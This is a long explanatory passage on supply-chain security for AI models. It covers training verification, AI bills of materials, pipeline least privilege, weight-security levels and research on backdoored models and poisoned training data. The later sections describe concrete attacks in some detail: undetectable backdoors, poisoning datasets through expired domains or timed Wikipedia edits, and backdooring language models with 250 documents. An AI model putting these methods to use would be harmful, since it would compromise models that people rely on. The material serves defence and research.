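If the team used settings that make training exactly repeatable, an auditor with the same type of GPU and the same software and data could rerun the training and expect an identical digest. This is affordable for fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, but the auditor would need to see the customers' support conversations. To check the base model this way, the auditor would have to pay for a second training run on a large cluster.

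Checking a sample of the training run takes less computation than repeating all of it. Suppose the builder divides the run into 100 segments, saves a checkpoint after each and publishes all the digests. The auditor then picks ten segments at random, reruns each from its starting checkpoint and checks whether the result matches the next one. This takes about a tenth of the original computation. If somebody tampered with 20 of the segments, the auditor has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of them. If somebody tampered with only one, the chance is 10%, and the auditor would have to repeat 95 segments for a 95% chance. The builder would also have to store 1.6 terabytes of checkpoints for a 16-gigabyte model, and usually much more, because training programs keep extra numbers for each weight.

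Even if an auditor repeats the training run perfectly, that does not show that the model is safe, because any poisoned examples in the dataset will produce the same backdoor again.

### Evidence from hardware

Hardware attestation replaces some of the trust in the builder with trust in a chip manufacturer. A suitable processor holds a private key that the manufacturer vouches for. When the machine starts, it hashes the software it loads and signs the resulting digests, which a verifier compares with an approved list. The training program can also hash its dataset, base model and output, and add these digests to the signed report. The builder could then misreport the dataset only by changing the program, which would change the program's digest.

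SLSA is drafting a Build Environment track. According to its list of current activities, the track would require build services to run on hardware that can measure and attest to the system's state, and to compare each environment's initial state with known good values. The draft may still change significantly.

The team would need to rent machines with this feature, and somebody would have to update the approved list whenever a driver or library changed. Customers would have to trust that nobody had extracted a key from a chip. The digests describe the software only as it was when loaded, so an attacker who later exploited a flaw in an approved program could go undetected.

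### Cryptographic proofs and FlashProve

A cryptographic proof can let a verifier confirm a calculation's result without repeating the calculation or trusting the machine that ran it. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, uses this kind of proof to show that a specific language model generated a specific reply (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

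The provider first computes a *commitment* to the weights, a 6.5-megabyte value that, like a digest, ties the provider to one model. Computing it takes about 39 minutes, and it can be used for roughly 16 million requests. For each request, the provider generates a proof that the committed model produced the reply. The proof for a request of 1,024 *tokens*, the units of text that a model reads and writes, is about 19 megabytes. The customer can check it in about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.

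Anthropic's team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion for each token. Proving replies took about 72 times as much work per GPU as serving the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. At the lower figure, a service that runs on ten GPUs would need about 720 to prove every reply.

The developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish three properties of the method. *Completeness* means a correctly made proof passes the check, *soundness* means nobody can feasibly make a passing proof of a false claim, and *zero knowledge* means the proof reveals only that the claim is true. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the code people run are equivalent, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

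Suppose the accounting company also offers its assistant online. Customers cannot tell whether the company has switched to a cheaper model or an intruder is changing the replies. FlashProve would let them detect both, if they knew which commitment to expect. It would not show how the model was trained. If poisoned training examples had given the model a backdoor, the proof for a harmful reply would still be valid, because the model did generate that reply.

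A proof of training would have to cover the whole calculation from *b*, *d*, *s*, *k* and *e* to *c*, including the repeated updates to the weights. FlashProve does not attempt this. If the overhead were also 72 times, a fine-tuning run of ten GPU-hours would take 720, and a base model that took a million GPU-hours to train would take 72 million. These figures are illustrative, because the overhead of proving updates could be higher or lower than that of proving replies. The proof would remove the need to trust the builder's account of the training but, like a repeated run, would not show whether the dataset was poisoned.

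### What an SBOM contains

Provenance describes how somebody made an artefact, and an SBOM lists what is in it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies in other countries updated their list of what an SBOM should contain in 2026. CISA's *Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* sets out 17 data fields. Eight describe each component:

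- its name, version and producer
- identifiers for looking it up in databases of known vulnerabilities
- its digest and the hash function used
- its licence
- its relationship to other components, such as which package includes it

The other nine fields describe the SBOM itself, including its author, signature, date and the tool that generated it. One records whether the author generated the SBOM before, during or after the build. An SBOM made from source code before the build may leave out something the build adds.

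CISA wants software bills of materials (SBOMs) to cover indirect dependencies, so that a company can conclude that a vulnerable package does not affect it if its SBOM does not list the package. CISA also wants SBOM authors to distinguish unknown information from information they are withholding. But it allows an SBOM to leave out non-code files. A team could arguably meet CISA's minimum with an SBOM that lists every Python package in its container but omits the model's weights.

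The two widely used formats for bills of materials are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. Programs can read both, and CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format that works with other tools. Both formats now cover AI models and datasets. CycloneDX treats a model as a type of component and lets users attach a description of its training and limitations. SPDX has separate record types for AI software and datasets and lets users link them with a relationship called "trained on".

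### What an AIBOM adds

Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft recommends generating an AIBOM after preparing the data, after training and at deployment, and again whenever the model or its data changes. A team that did not train the model can compile an AIBOM from its published description and files, but for a closed model the result may contain only the supplier's name, a version number and a digest. AIBOMs are often incomplete even for models whose developers publish more.

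In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a common list of contents. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) calls the document an "SBOM for AI" and divides its 50 elements into seven clusters:

- *Metadata* (10 elements) covers the AIBOM itself, including its author, date, signature and the relationships between components.
- *System-level properties* (9) covers the whole AI system: its components, its intended use, and how data moves through it and to outside services.
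- *Models* (13) includes each model's name, version, producer, digest, licence, training methods and *lineage*, meaning the models from which somebody derived it.
- *Dataset properties* (10) includes each dataset's digest, licence, sensitivity and provenance, such as who collected and labelled it.
- *Infrastructure* (2) covers the software needed to run the system and a link to any list of its hardware.
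- *Security properties* (4) covers protective measures, certifications, security policy and known vulnerabilities.
- *Key performance indicators* (2) covers security test results and operating figures such as uptime.

The team's AI bill of materials would therefore include its 16-gigabyte base model, the public dataset and the contractors' answers, none of which has to appear in an ordinary software bill of materials. The working group considered adding an element for how much a system can decide on its own, but left it out. That element would help a company estimate the damage a compromised agent could do.

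None of the 50 elements is specifically for recording which datasets were used to train a particular model. Lineage is part of the general description of a model, along with its abilities and limitations, and the training element covers methods. An author should record the link elsewhere, because tracing a poisoned dataset depends on it. If a system contains three models and five datasets, and one dataset is poisoned, separate lists of models and datasets do not show which models to withdraw.

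The G7 list is voluntary, although some laws require SBOMs, including the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

### Tracing a poisoned dataset

Suppose that a researcher announces that the public dataset in the team's training data contains poisoned examples. By now the company has several products, and its AIBOMs list these inputs:

| Artefact | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Cleaned dataset | Public dataset, old support conversations |
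| Checkpoint A | Base model, old support conversations |
| Checkpoint B | Base model, cleaned dataset |
| Assistant 1.0 | Checkpoint A |
| Assistant 2.0 | Checkpoint B |
| Invoice adapter | Checkpoint B, sample invoices |
| Invoice reader | Checkpoint B, invoice adapter |
| Practice answers | Checkpoint B |
| Phone model | Practice answers |

The practice answers are replies that the team generated with checkpoint B in order to train a smaller model for phones.

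A program can find the affected artefacts by starting with the public dataset's digest and repeatedly adding everything that has an affected input. The first round adds the cleaned dataset and the second adds checkpoint B. The third adds Assistant 2.0, the invoice adapter, the invoice reader and the practice answers. The fourth adds the phone model, and the fifth adds nothing. The company should therefore investigate one checkpoint, one adapter and three products. It also needs its delivery records to find out which customers have these artefacts, because an AIBOM does not list customers.

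Without these records, an engineer might well miss the phone model, because nobody trained it on the public dataset directly. The search works only if the team recorded the practice answers as a dataset derived from checkpoint B.

Assistant 1.0 does not appear in the results, but the company cannot yet declare it safe. If the base model's developer used the same public dataset, every product on the list descends from that dataset. If the developer's AIBOM marks the training data as unknown, the search cannot show whether this happened. A search by digest can also miss a copy of the dataset saved in another file format, so the team should search by name and source too.

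The search can also return harmless artefacts. The team's cleaning script may have removed the poisoned examples, or there may have been too few to affect checkpoint B. Only tests of the checkpoint itself could help establish whether it is harmless.

Nothing in the AIBOM prompted this search. Before the researcher's announcement, its record of the public dataset was complete and correct, and the digest in it matched the poisoned file. CISA therefore presents SBOMs as a way to respond faster to news of a vulnerability. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that an AIBOM is not enough on its own and must be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

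CISA notes that a signature on an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) can show that the document has not changed since its author signed it, but that accuracy and completeness need separate checks. If an attacker alters the dataset before the team generates the AIBOM, the document will contain the altered file's digest under the team's valid signature. Ngo's claim that signing an AIBOM makes it tamper-proof and provides verifiable evidence of the integrity of a model's inputs is therefore too strong.

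Comparing the AI bill of materials (AIBOM) with the delivered files can reveal some tampering. If a scan of the container finds a package that the AIBOM does not list, or a weight file whose digest differs from the one listed, somebody has either made a mistake or changed the container. But an attacker who can replace both the container and an unsigned AIBOM can make them match.

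## How least privilege and limits on third-party access contain a breach

A malicious release from a package's real publisher can pass all the accounting team's checks of digests, signatures and provenance. Once the package is running, the harm it can do depends mostly on what it can access.

### Access as a graph

Suppose that a malicious package gets into the team's *test job*, the part of the pipeline that tests each proposed change. To see how far the attacker could go, the team can draw its programs, credentials and systems as a graph, with an arrow wherever one gives access to another. Starting from the test job, it repeats three steps until they add nothing new:

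1. Add every credential that the reached programs and systems hold or can request.
2. Add every system that those credentials open.
3. Add every program whose code, settings or stored files the attacker could now change.

The test job holds a cloud key and a token that can write to the code repository. The cloud key opens the data store, so the attacker can poison training examples. With the repository token, the attacker can edit the release workflow, which holds the token for publishing the container. The attacker can therefore reach every customer through the container, even though the test job never held the publishing token. If the test job's only credential were a read-only repository token, the attacker could do no more than copy the source code.

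Breaches are likely enough to plan for. As an illustration, suppose the team uses 30 outside tools and each has a 1% chance of a compromise in any year. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one compromise is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26

or about 26%. Real tools share maintainers and dependencies, so the chances are not fully independent. In the extreme case where all 30 fall together or not at all, the chance of any compromise is only 1%, but the team then has 30 to deal with at once.

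Least privilege doesn't change these chances, but it reduces the loss. Malware that gets into a build job exposes every secret the job holds, so splitting up the job limits what a breach can expose. Suppose twelve tools each need a different secret and carry the same 1% yearly risk. If they all run in one job, there is an 11% chance each year of exposing all twelve secrets, for an average loss of 1.4 secrets a year. If each tool runs in a separate job with only its own secret, the chance of at least one breach is still 11%, but the average loss falls to 0.12 secrets a year. Most of this gain disappears if the twelve jobs all install the same malicious package.

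### Delaying and filtering new releases

A *waiting period*, or cooldown, makes update tools ignore any version published in the last few days. This blocks the first step of many attacks, in which automated tools pick up a malicious release before anybody has examined it. In September 2025 an attacker stole one maintainer's login and published malicious versions of several very popular JavaScript packages, which stayed available for about two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which had a window of opportunity of less than a week.

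The main Python installers can now enforce a waiting period before installing a new release. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, has offered one for its proposals since July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects adopted it in the first ten months, most often with a delay of seven days. GitHub has since made a three-day delay the default.

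Waiting also delays fixes. Dependabot exempts security updates, but only after somebody has published an advisory about the flaw, and a fix may come out before then. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), a study of Java projects, found that most of the delay in adopting fixes came before Dependabot had proposed them. Many projects took so long that three more days would hardly matter, unless attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

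*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait to install new releases rely on others to install the malware first and get hacked. If every attack came to light that way, a universal waiting period would only postpone the damage, but security companies can also scan new releases without using them in a real product. The objection is stronger for malware that scanners miss. GitHub itself says that a waiting period does little against a dormant backdoor or a compromised build system.

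A delay on adopting new releases can also be counted from the wrong date. For build actions, Dependabot counts from the date of the underlying commit, so an action committed 100 days ago and released yesterday meets a seven-day minimum age. Git lets whoever makes a commit choose its date, so an attacker can easily avoid the delay by backdating the commit.

An *internal mirror* is a private registry that contains only versions the team has approved. If the pipeline can install packages only from this mirror, a new malicious release cannot enter the pipeline until somebody approves it. But engineers have to wait for packages they want to try, and somebody has to review the requests. A mirror that automatically copies everything from PyPI will copy the malware too. The mirror is also an attractive target, because whoever controls it can change every build.

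Build actions need a similar filter. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) argues that institutions should treat them more strictly than ordinary packages, because an action can influence how software is built, signed and published. In February 2026, GitHub (2026) began letting all its customers list which actions may run in their repositories.

### Narrow tokens and separate jobs

A *scoped token* works only for particular operations on particular systems. It prevents malware from using a credential for something its owner never needed to do. Engineers have to work out which permissions each program needs, and a program fails if they leave one out.

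The pipeline service may not allow a token to be limited to the permissions a single step needs. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) explains that a GitHub Actions pipeline consists of jobs, each a sequence of steps, and that every step in a job shares the same repository token. In one of the paper's examples, the second of three steps only needs to read which files a proposed change affects, but the third posts comments on the change, so both have write access to proposed changes. Anyone who compromised the second step could use this access to approve proposed changes.

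The team could put each step in its own job, but jobs do not share files, so engineers would have to pass data between them explicitly. Granite instead keeps the real token in a separate program, which forwards a step's request only if that step's policy allows it. In tests on workflows from 46 projects, Granite removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had it and slowed steps by about 8% on average. Every job that worked before still worked, apart from one that Granite blocked deliberately. However, Granite protects only GitHub's own token, not cloud keys or other secrets. A malicious step can also alter a file that a later step has permission to save to the repository.

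Separate test and release environments stop an attacker who has compromised a test from moving on to a real release. Each environment has its own accounts and keys, so the team has twice as many settings to maintain. Storage has to be separate too, because if the release job reuses files that the test job saved to a shared cache, malware in the test job can reach the release without any credential.

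*Disposable build machines*, which the service deletes after each job, stop malware from waiting on a machine for the next job's secrets. They don't protect the secrets in the current job. Each new machine also has to download the files again, which takes about two minutes for the team's 16-gigabyte base model at one gigabit per second. Deleting a machine also deletes the evidence on it, unless the team sends the logs elsewhere.

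### Publishing without a stored password

Suppose that the team also publishes a small Python package that lets customers' programs call the assistant. It could keep a PyPI upload token in its pipeline, but malware could steal the token and use it months later. *Trusted publishing*, which PyPI introduced in April 2023 (PyPI's *Introducing 'Trusted Publishers'* (2023)), removes the stored token:

1. A maintainer tells PyPI which repository and workflow may publish the package.
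2. When the workflow runs, it obtains an identity token from GitHub that names the repository and workflow.
3. PyPI checks GitHub's signature and compares those names with the maintainer's settings.
4. If they match, PyPI issues an upload token that expires within 15 minutes.

This blocks an attacker who searches the pipeline's settings or old logs for a password to use later. Setting it up takes little work, and maintainers no longer have to create and replace tokens. But the upload token covers every package that trusts the same workflow, according to PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details*. If six packages trust it, an attacker who steals one token can replace the newest version of all six.

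An attacker who can run code in the publishing workflow doesn't need a stored password. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a JavaScript project, in about six minutes. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says they used the project's own trusted publisher and did not alter its publishing workflow. They exploited a badly configured workflow for handling outsiders' proposed changes, planted files in a cache, and read the identity token from the build machine's memory. The 15-minute limit would not have helped, because publishing took less than half that time.

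PyPI's *Security model and considerations* advises maintainers to guard a trusted publisher as carefully as an upload token. It recommends building the package in one job and publishing it in another that does nothing else. This keeps malicious build tools away from the publishing token, but they can still alter the package during the build, as they can under SLSA's Build level 3.

The same problem affects cloud access. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* describes malware that copied stored secrets and tried to request new tokens from cloud services. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder concluded that a build system able to request tokens "is itself a credential". Such a machine is still a risk after every password is deleted from it, because the cloud service recognises the machine and issues tokens to any program on it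 that makes a valid request. On the access graph, the team should draw an arrow from each job to every token it could request, including those it has never requested.

The team can shorten that list by setting conditions at the cloud provider. For example, the provider could issue a token for the data store only to the training workflow in *ledger/assistant*, and only when it runs from a protected branch. GitHub tells users to set at least one such condition, because otherwise untrusted repositories could request tokens for the users' cloud resources.

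### Approval and outbound connections

*Two-person approval* stops an attacker with one stolen account from changing the code or publishing a release. PyPI suggests requiring a reviewer's approval before the publishing job can start. In a team of five, an urgent repair at night then needs a second person to be available. People who approve twenty routine releases a week may also stop reading them. The approval has to come from an account that no program in the pipeline can use, or a compromised step like the one in Granite's example could supply it.

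An *outbound allowlist* limits which internet addresses a build machine can contact, which stops malware from sending stolen secrets to the attacker. The malware in Microsoft's package sent everything to a public message-collecting site, which few allowlists would include. GitHub (2026) said in its March security roadmap that the build machines it rents out could connect to any address. It planned to add a firewall outside the machine, where malware with full control of the machine could not switch it off. Other companies already sell outbound blocking. StepSecurity's product covers GitHub's Linux, Windows and macOS machines (Kurmi, 2026, *Harden-Runner Block Mode Now Available for macOS and Windows GitHub-Hosted Runners*).

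An allowlist breaks a build whenever a package moves to a new address or an engineer adds a data source. GitHub's plan lets customers record connections for a while before they block any. Attackers can also use addresses that the list has to permit, and a build on GitHub could hardly block GitHub. Moazen and colleagues describe malware that saved stolen secrets in the victims' own GitHub repositories, and an earlier attack that printed secrets in the build logs.

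### Taking access away

Under least privilege, a program has access only for as long as it needs it, and that need ends when the team learns that an attacker controls the program. The team therefore has to be able to revoke credentials as well as issue them. After PyPI quarantined the first malicious version of Microsoft's package, the attacker uploaded a second, because the quarantine had not revoked the attacker's permission to publish.

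The team should stop the malware before replacing its keys, because malware that is still running can steal the new ones. StepSecurity advises users of the Microsoft package to isolate affected machines before they run Python again, and then to rebuild from a clean system. It also warns that replacing stored secrets does not cancel identity tokens that a service has already issued. The team has to end those sessions separately or wait for them to expire. The team should also look for any keys, accounts or trusted publishers that the attacker added.

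PyPI attaches a trusted publisher to the package rather than the person who registered it, so removing a former maintainer's account leaves the publisher in place. A contractor who had registered a personal repository as a trusted publisher could still publish from it after leaving.

### Contractors, suppliers and coding agents

The team can apply the same reasoning to everyone outside it who needs access. The joint guidance from eight countries' agencies, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also publishes, tells organisations to find out which AI suppliers can see their data and how they use it. Contracts should set security requirements, and suppliers should report incidents when they discover them. The guidance says little about how to limit each kind of outsider. The accounting team might choose these limits:

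| Identity | What it can reach | For how long | Data it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor who grades answers | A folder for new grades | One batch | Conversations without customers' names |
| Vendor who repairs the training server | That server, while an engineer watches | One visit | None |
| External security tester | A copy of the assistant | Two weeks | Invented accounts |
| Coding agent | One branch of the code | One task | Source code and invented test data |

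Each contractor needs a separate account. If four contractors share a login, the team cannot tell who changed a grade, and it cannot remove one contractor without interrupting the others. Limiting each account to submitting grades would not stop a contractor from submitting poisoned ones, but it would stop the contractor from changing older examples. The separate account would also show which grades to discard.

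A coding agent should have its own account rather than use an engineer's login, because hidden instructions can redirect it. The agent can then propose changes for a person to review. It should not be able to edit the workflow files, because it could then write a job that requests tokens the agent lacks. GitHub has released a preview of rules, included in its 2026 roadmap, on which people and automated programs, such as its Copilot agent, may start a workflow.

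Willison (2026) counts every maintainer of a package the team uses as a possible way in. The team cannot assign accounts to these maintainers, has no contract with them and mostly does not know their names, so it can only limit what their code can access once it is running.

### Security levels for model weights

Developers of the most capable models also have to consider attackers who want the weights themselves. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation RAND, proposed five security levels in a report called *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the attackers that a developer could probably keep out:

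- Level 1: amateurs
- Level 2: professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target
- Level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders
- Level 4: routine operations by the most capable state hacking organisations
- Level 5: those organisations' highest-priority operations

According to a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company, *Securing AI Model Weights* identified 38 distinct methods of attack. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends that report's approach of defining security levels to research ideas, with a separate set of five levels. Ideas are harder to contain than weights because a researcher can reveal one in a short conversation.

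The other direction is a detailed standard for level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published as a first draft in March, assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion. The draft puts the weights in *weight enclaves*, isolated groups of machines that run only tested and signed code. At least two authorised people must approve important operations on the weights, and vendors who enter the secure area need a constant escort. Outside data is held in a separate area for screening, although Thiergart and colleagues say that no available method reliably detects poisoned data from a sophisticated attacker.

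A physical limit on the enclave's outbound connection is meant to protect the weights even if every other defence fails. At an illustrative limit of 10 kilobytes a second, copying out a terabyte of weights would take more than three years. The limit does little to protect credentials, because a password is small enough to send out almost instantly.

The developers' own statements describe some of the same measures at lower levels. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that access to its weights required authorisation from two people and that it had begun limiting the rate at which data could leave the systems holding them. It said these protections were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, including level 4 for a model that could replace a team of AI researchers at similar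 cost. Outsiders can check little of what the companies say they do or intend to do.

Parts of level 5 also depend on hardware that developers cannot yet buy. Thiergart and colleagues say current AI chips fall short, partly because their makers do not promise protection against physical attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists hardware protection for weights among the problems that still need work.

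### The cost to research

Researchers often need to revise and rerun a failed experiment within minutes. The draft level 5 standard forbids interactive programming inside weight enclaves, so a researcher who wants to examine a model's weights directly would have to submit each change for testing and signing. A company that accepted this delay could fall behind one that did not. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that developers have to reach level 5 without giving up productivity or national competitiveness.

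Thiergart and colleagues reply that the strictest rules need to cover only the machines that touch the weights. Elsewhere on the company's isolated network, people and AI models could run unreviewed experiments on confined machines with few privileges. This would help someone testing a new data-cleaning method, but not someone whose experiment requires the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also want developers to prepare the buildings and hardware now, so that they could move to level 5 within six months of deciding to. Developers could then put off the disruption to daily work until the threat justified it, though they would have to pay for construction well before that.

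Strict controls can also backfire if researchers copy data to their own computers to avoid them. A slow approval process may therefore create access paths that the access graph doesn't show. This objection is much weaker for a company like the accounting firm. Replacing a stored upload token saves work, and Granite's 8% delay is small compared with a training run that takes hours.

Security may conflict with research most seriously when training spans several sites. Thiergart and colleagues require large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted disks, because they are unsure whether any long-distance connection could withstand a state attacker. Ordinary distributed training exchanges updates far too often for disk deliveries to be practical. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one disk delivery a day, but they call the idea speculative.

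## Proofs and experiments on poisoned data and backdoored weights

If the accounting team could rule out a backdoor by inspecting its base model's weights, it would hardly need to know who trained the model or on what data. Researchers have studied what inspection can detect by proving its limits and by planting backdoors and then looking for them.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that someone who trains a model for a client can sometimes hide a backdoor that the client has no practical way to detect. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loan applications. The company is dishonest and wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details,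 such as the last digits of the requested amount.

Suppose that honest training produces a classifier *h*, which answers +1 or −1. Dishonest training produces a different classifier *g* and a secret key. With the key, the company can turn any input *x* into a very similar input *x′* for which

*g*(*x′*) = −*g*(*x*)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish *g* from *h* without the key. An efficient algorithm runs in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, so it cannot try every key.

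The first result holds for any classifier, but only against *black-box* testers, who can only submit inputs and see the answers. The company adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, and reverses the answer if it does. A tester would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor, so even one who can query both the original classifier and the altered one cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. Seeing some working triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones. The proof assumes only that secure signatures exist, which everybody who signs software already assumes.

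A tester who can read the model might notice the extra component. The second result covers *white-box* testers, who have the weights, the training data and the random numbers that the company used. It applies to two simple kinds of model: those based on *random Fourier features* and networks with a single hidden layer. Both contain a layer of random numbers that training does not change. The dishonest company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data, but chooses those numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. In the Fourier model, finding the pattern would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. For the single-layer network, the proof assumes that it is hard to solve the *planted clique* problem, which is to find a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random network.

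Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors in classifiers are undetectable under standard assumptions. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under those assumptions is too broad, because a real attacker may plant a backdoor that is easy to find. Their white-box result also doesn't cover language models, whose training adjusts every layer over many steps. They leave open whether the white-box backdoors would survive further training, although they show that the signature-based kind can.

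In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models (cited in Kaneko, 2026, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*). They claim that a tester with full access to the weights cannot feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor. This is a weaker claim than undetectability, because the tester may still notice that the weights look odd.

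A possible defence is to verify the training instead of the model. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the check would have to cover the random numbers too, since their white-box attack changes nothing else. An attestation with correct digests for the data, code and settings could therefore still accompany a backdoored model. The client could prevent this attack by choosing the random numbers itself.

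### What poisoned data cannot hide

An attacker who can only poison the training data has fewer options than one who runs the training, and Kaneko proved a result about such attackers that favours the defender. Let *V*(*x*) be 1 if the input *x* contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker prepares *m* examples, with the malicious response wherever *V*(*x*) = 1 and an ordinary response elsewhere. The argument then runs as follows:

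1. The training program learns about *V* only from these *m* examples.
2. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the program has learned to recognise the trigger from *m* examples.
3. A defender who has *m* similar examples, and knows which contain the trigger, can run the same program and recognise the trigger equally well.
4. If the trigger is too complicated for the defender to learn in this way, it is also too complicated for the attacker to install.

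Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, a list counted as a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models handled 86% to 94% of new lists as the attacker intended, and the defender's models identified 85% to 93% correctly. In another version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The models memorised most of their training examples, but neither the backdoored models nor the defender's models did better than guessing on new lists.

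This proof assumes that the defender starts with examples of the trigger, but the accounting team has never seen one. It also excludes attackers who edit the weights or choose the random numbers, so it is compatible with the results of Goldwasser and colleagues.

### Buying part of a dataset

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheap way for an attacker to get bad examples into large public image datasets. Because of storage costs and copyright, maintainers often publish only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a listed website's domain name expires, anybody can buy it and supply different images.

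Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets and found that they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. They bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests, but did not supply any images. In six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

To measure the effect safely, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. Attempts to make the model give a chosen image a particular wrong label succeeded 60% of the time, and attempts to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

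Digests prevent this attack if the maintainer records one for each image when collecting it and the download program discards any image that does not match. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets published SHA-256 digests, and the most popular download program gained an option to check them.

The check also discards images that websites have legitimately resized or recompressed. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. Requiring a match would discard 62% of the images still available. A *perceptual hash*, which is designed to stay the same after small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match it. The accounting team would avoid this loss if its public dataset came as a fixed set of files,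 because nobody has a legitimate reason to alter those.

### When the digest comes too late

For a dataset, as for the base model, the result of a digest check depends on when the attacker acted:

| When the attacker changes an example | What the digest check finds |
|---|---|
| Before the maintainer records the digest | A match, because the digest describes the poisoned example |
| Between the recording and the team's download | A mismatch, so the team discards the example |
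| Between the team's download and training | A mismatch, but only if the team checks again before training |

Wikipedia illustrates the first case. Many language models are trained on its published snapshots. At the time of the research, Wikipedia made a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when a given article would be copied. A vandal could insert a false sentence just beforehand, and the snapshot would keep it even if an editor removed it from the live page an hour later. Without making any edits themselves, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, ignoring bans and limits on how fast people can edit.

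If Wikipedia published a digest of that snapshot, every user's copy would contain the false sentence and still match the digest. Pinning the snapshot would be worse, because the team would keep training on the vandalised article after later snapshots had dropped it.

Maintainers who add digests to an old dataset face the same difficulty. Carlini and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M about five months after its release and found that roughly 175 million images differed at least slightly from the originals. They had no copy of the original files, and digests calculated from such a late download would certify whatever the websites were supplying by then.

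Maintainers can reduce the risk by waiting before they record the digest. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia hold each snapshot and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. They estimate that editors would catch 90% of malicious edits if they had a day to make corrections, compared with 50% if they had five minutes. Like a cooldown on new packages, a delay does little against a change that nobody recognises as malicious.

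### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier studies usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data. By that measure large models seemed fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their data is far more text than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage matters. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

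They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document had ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They measured success by *perplexity*, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

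With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it succeeded at every size, and the increase in perplexity exceeded 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the largest model read

250 × 1,680 = 420,000

poisoned tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. It had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, and this had not diluted the poison.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The accounting team therefore could not protect itself from a dishonest contractor by adding more clean examples.

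Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that a developer normally gives a base model before releasing it. They also leave open whether behaviours more complicated than producing gibberish need more examples.

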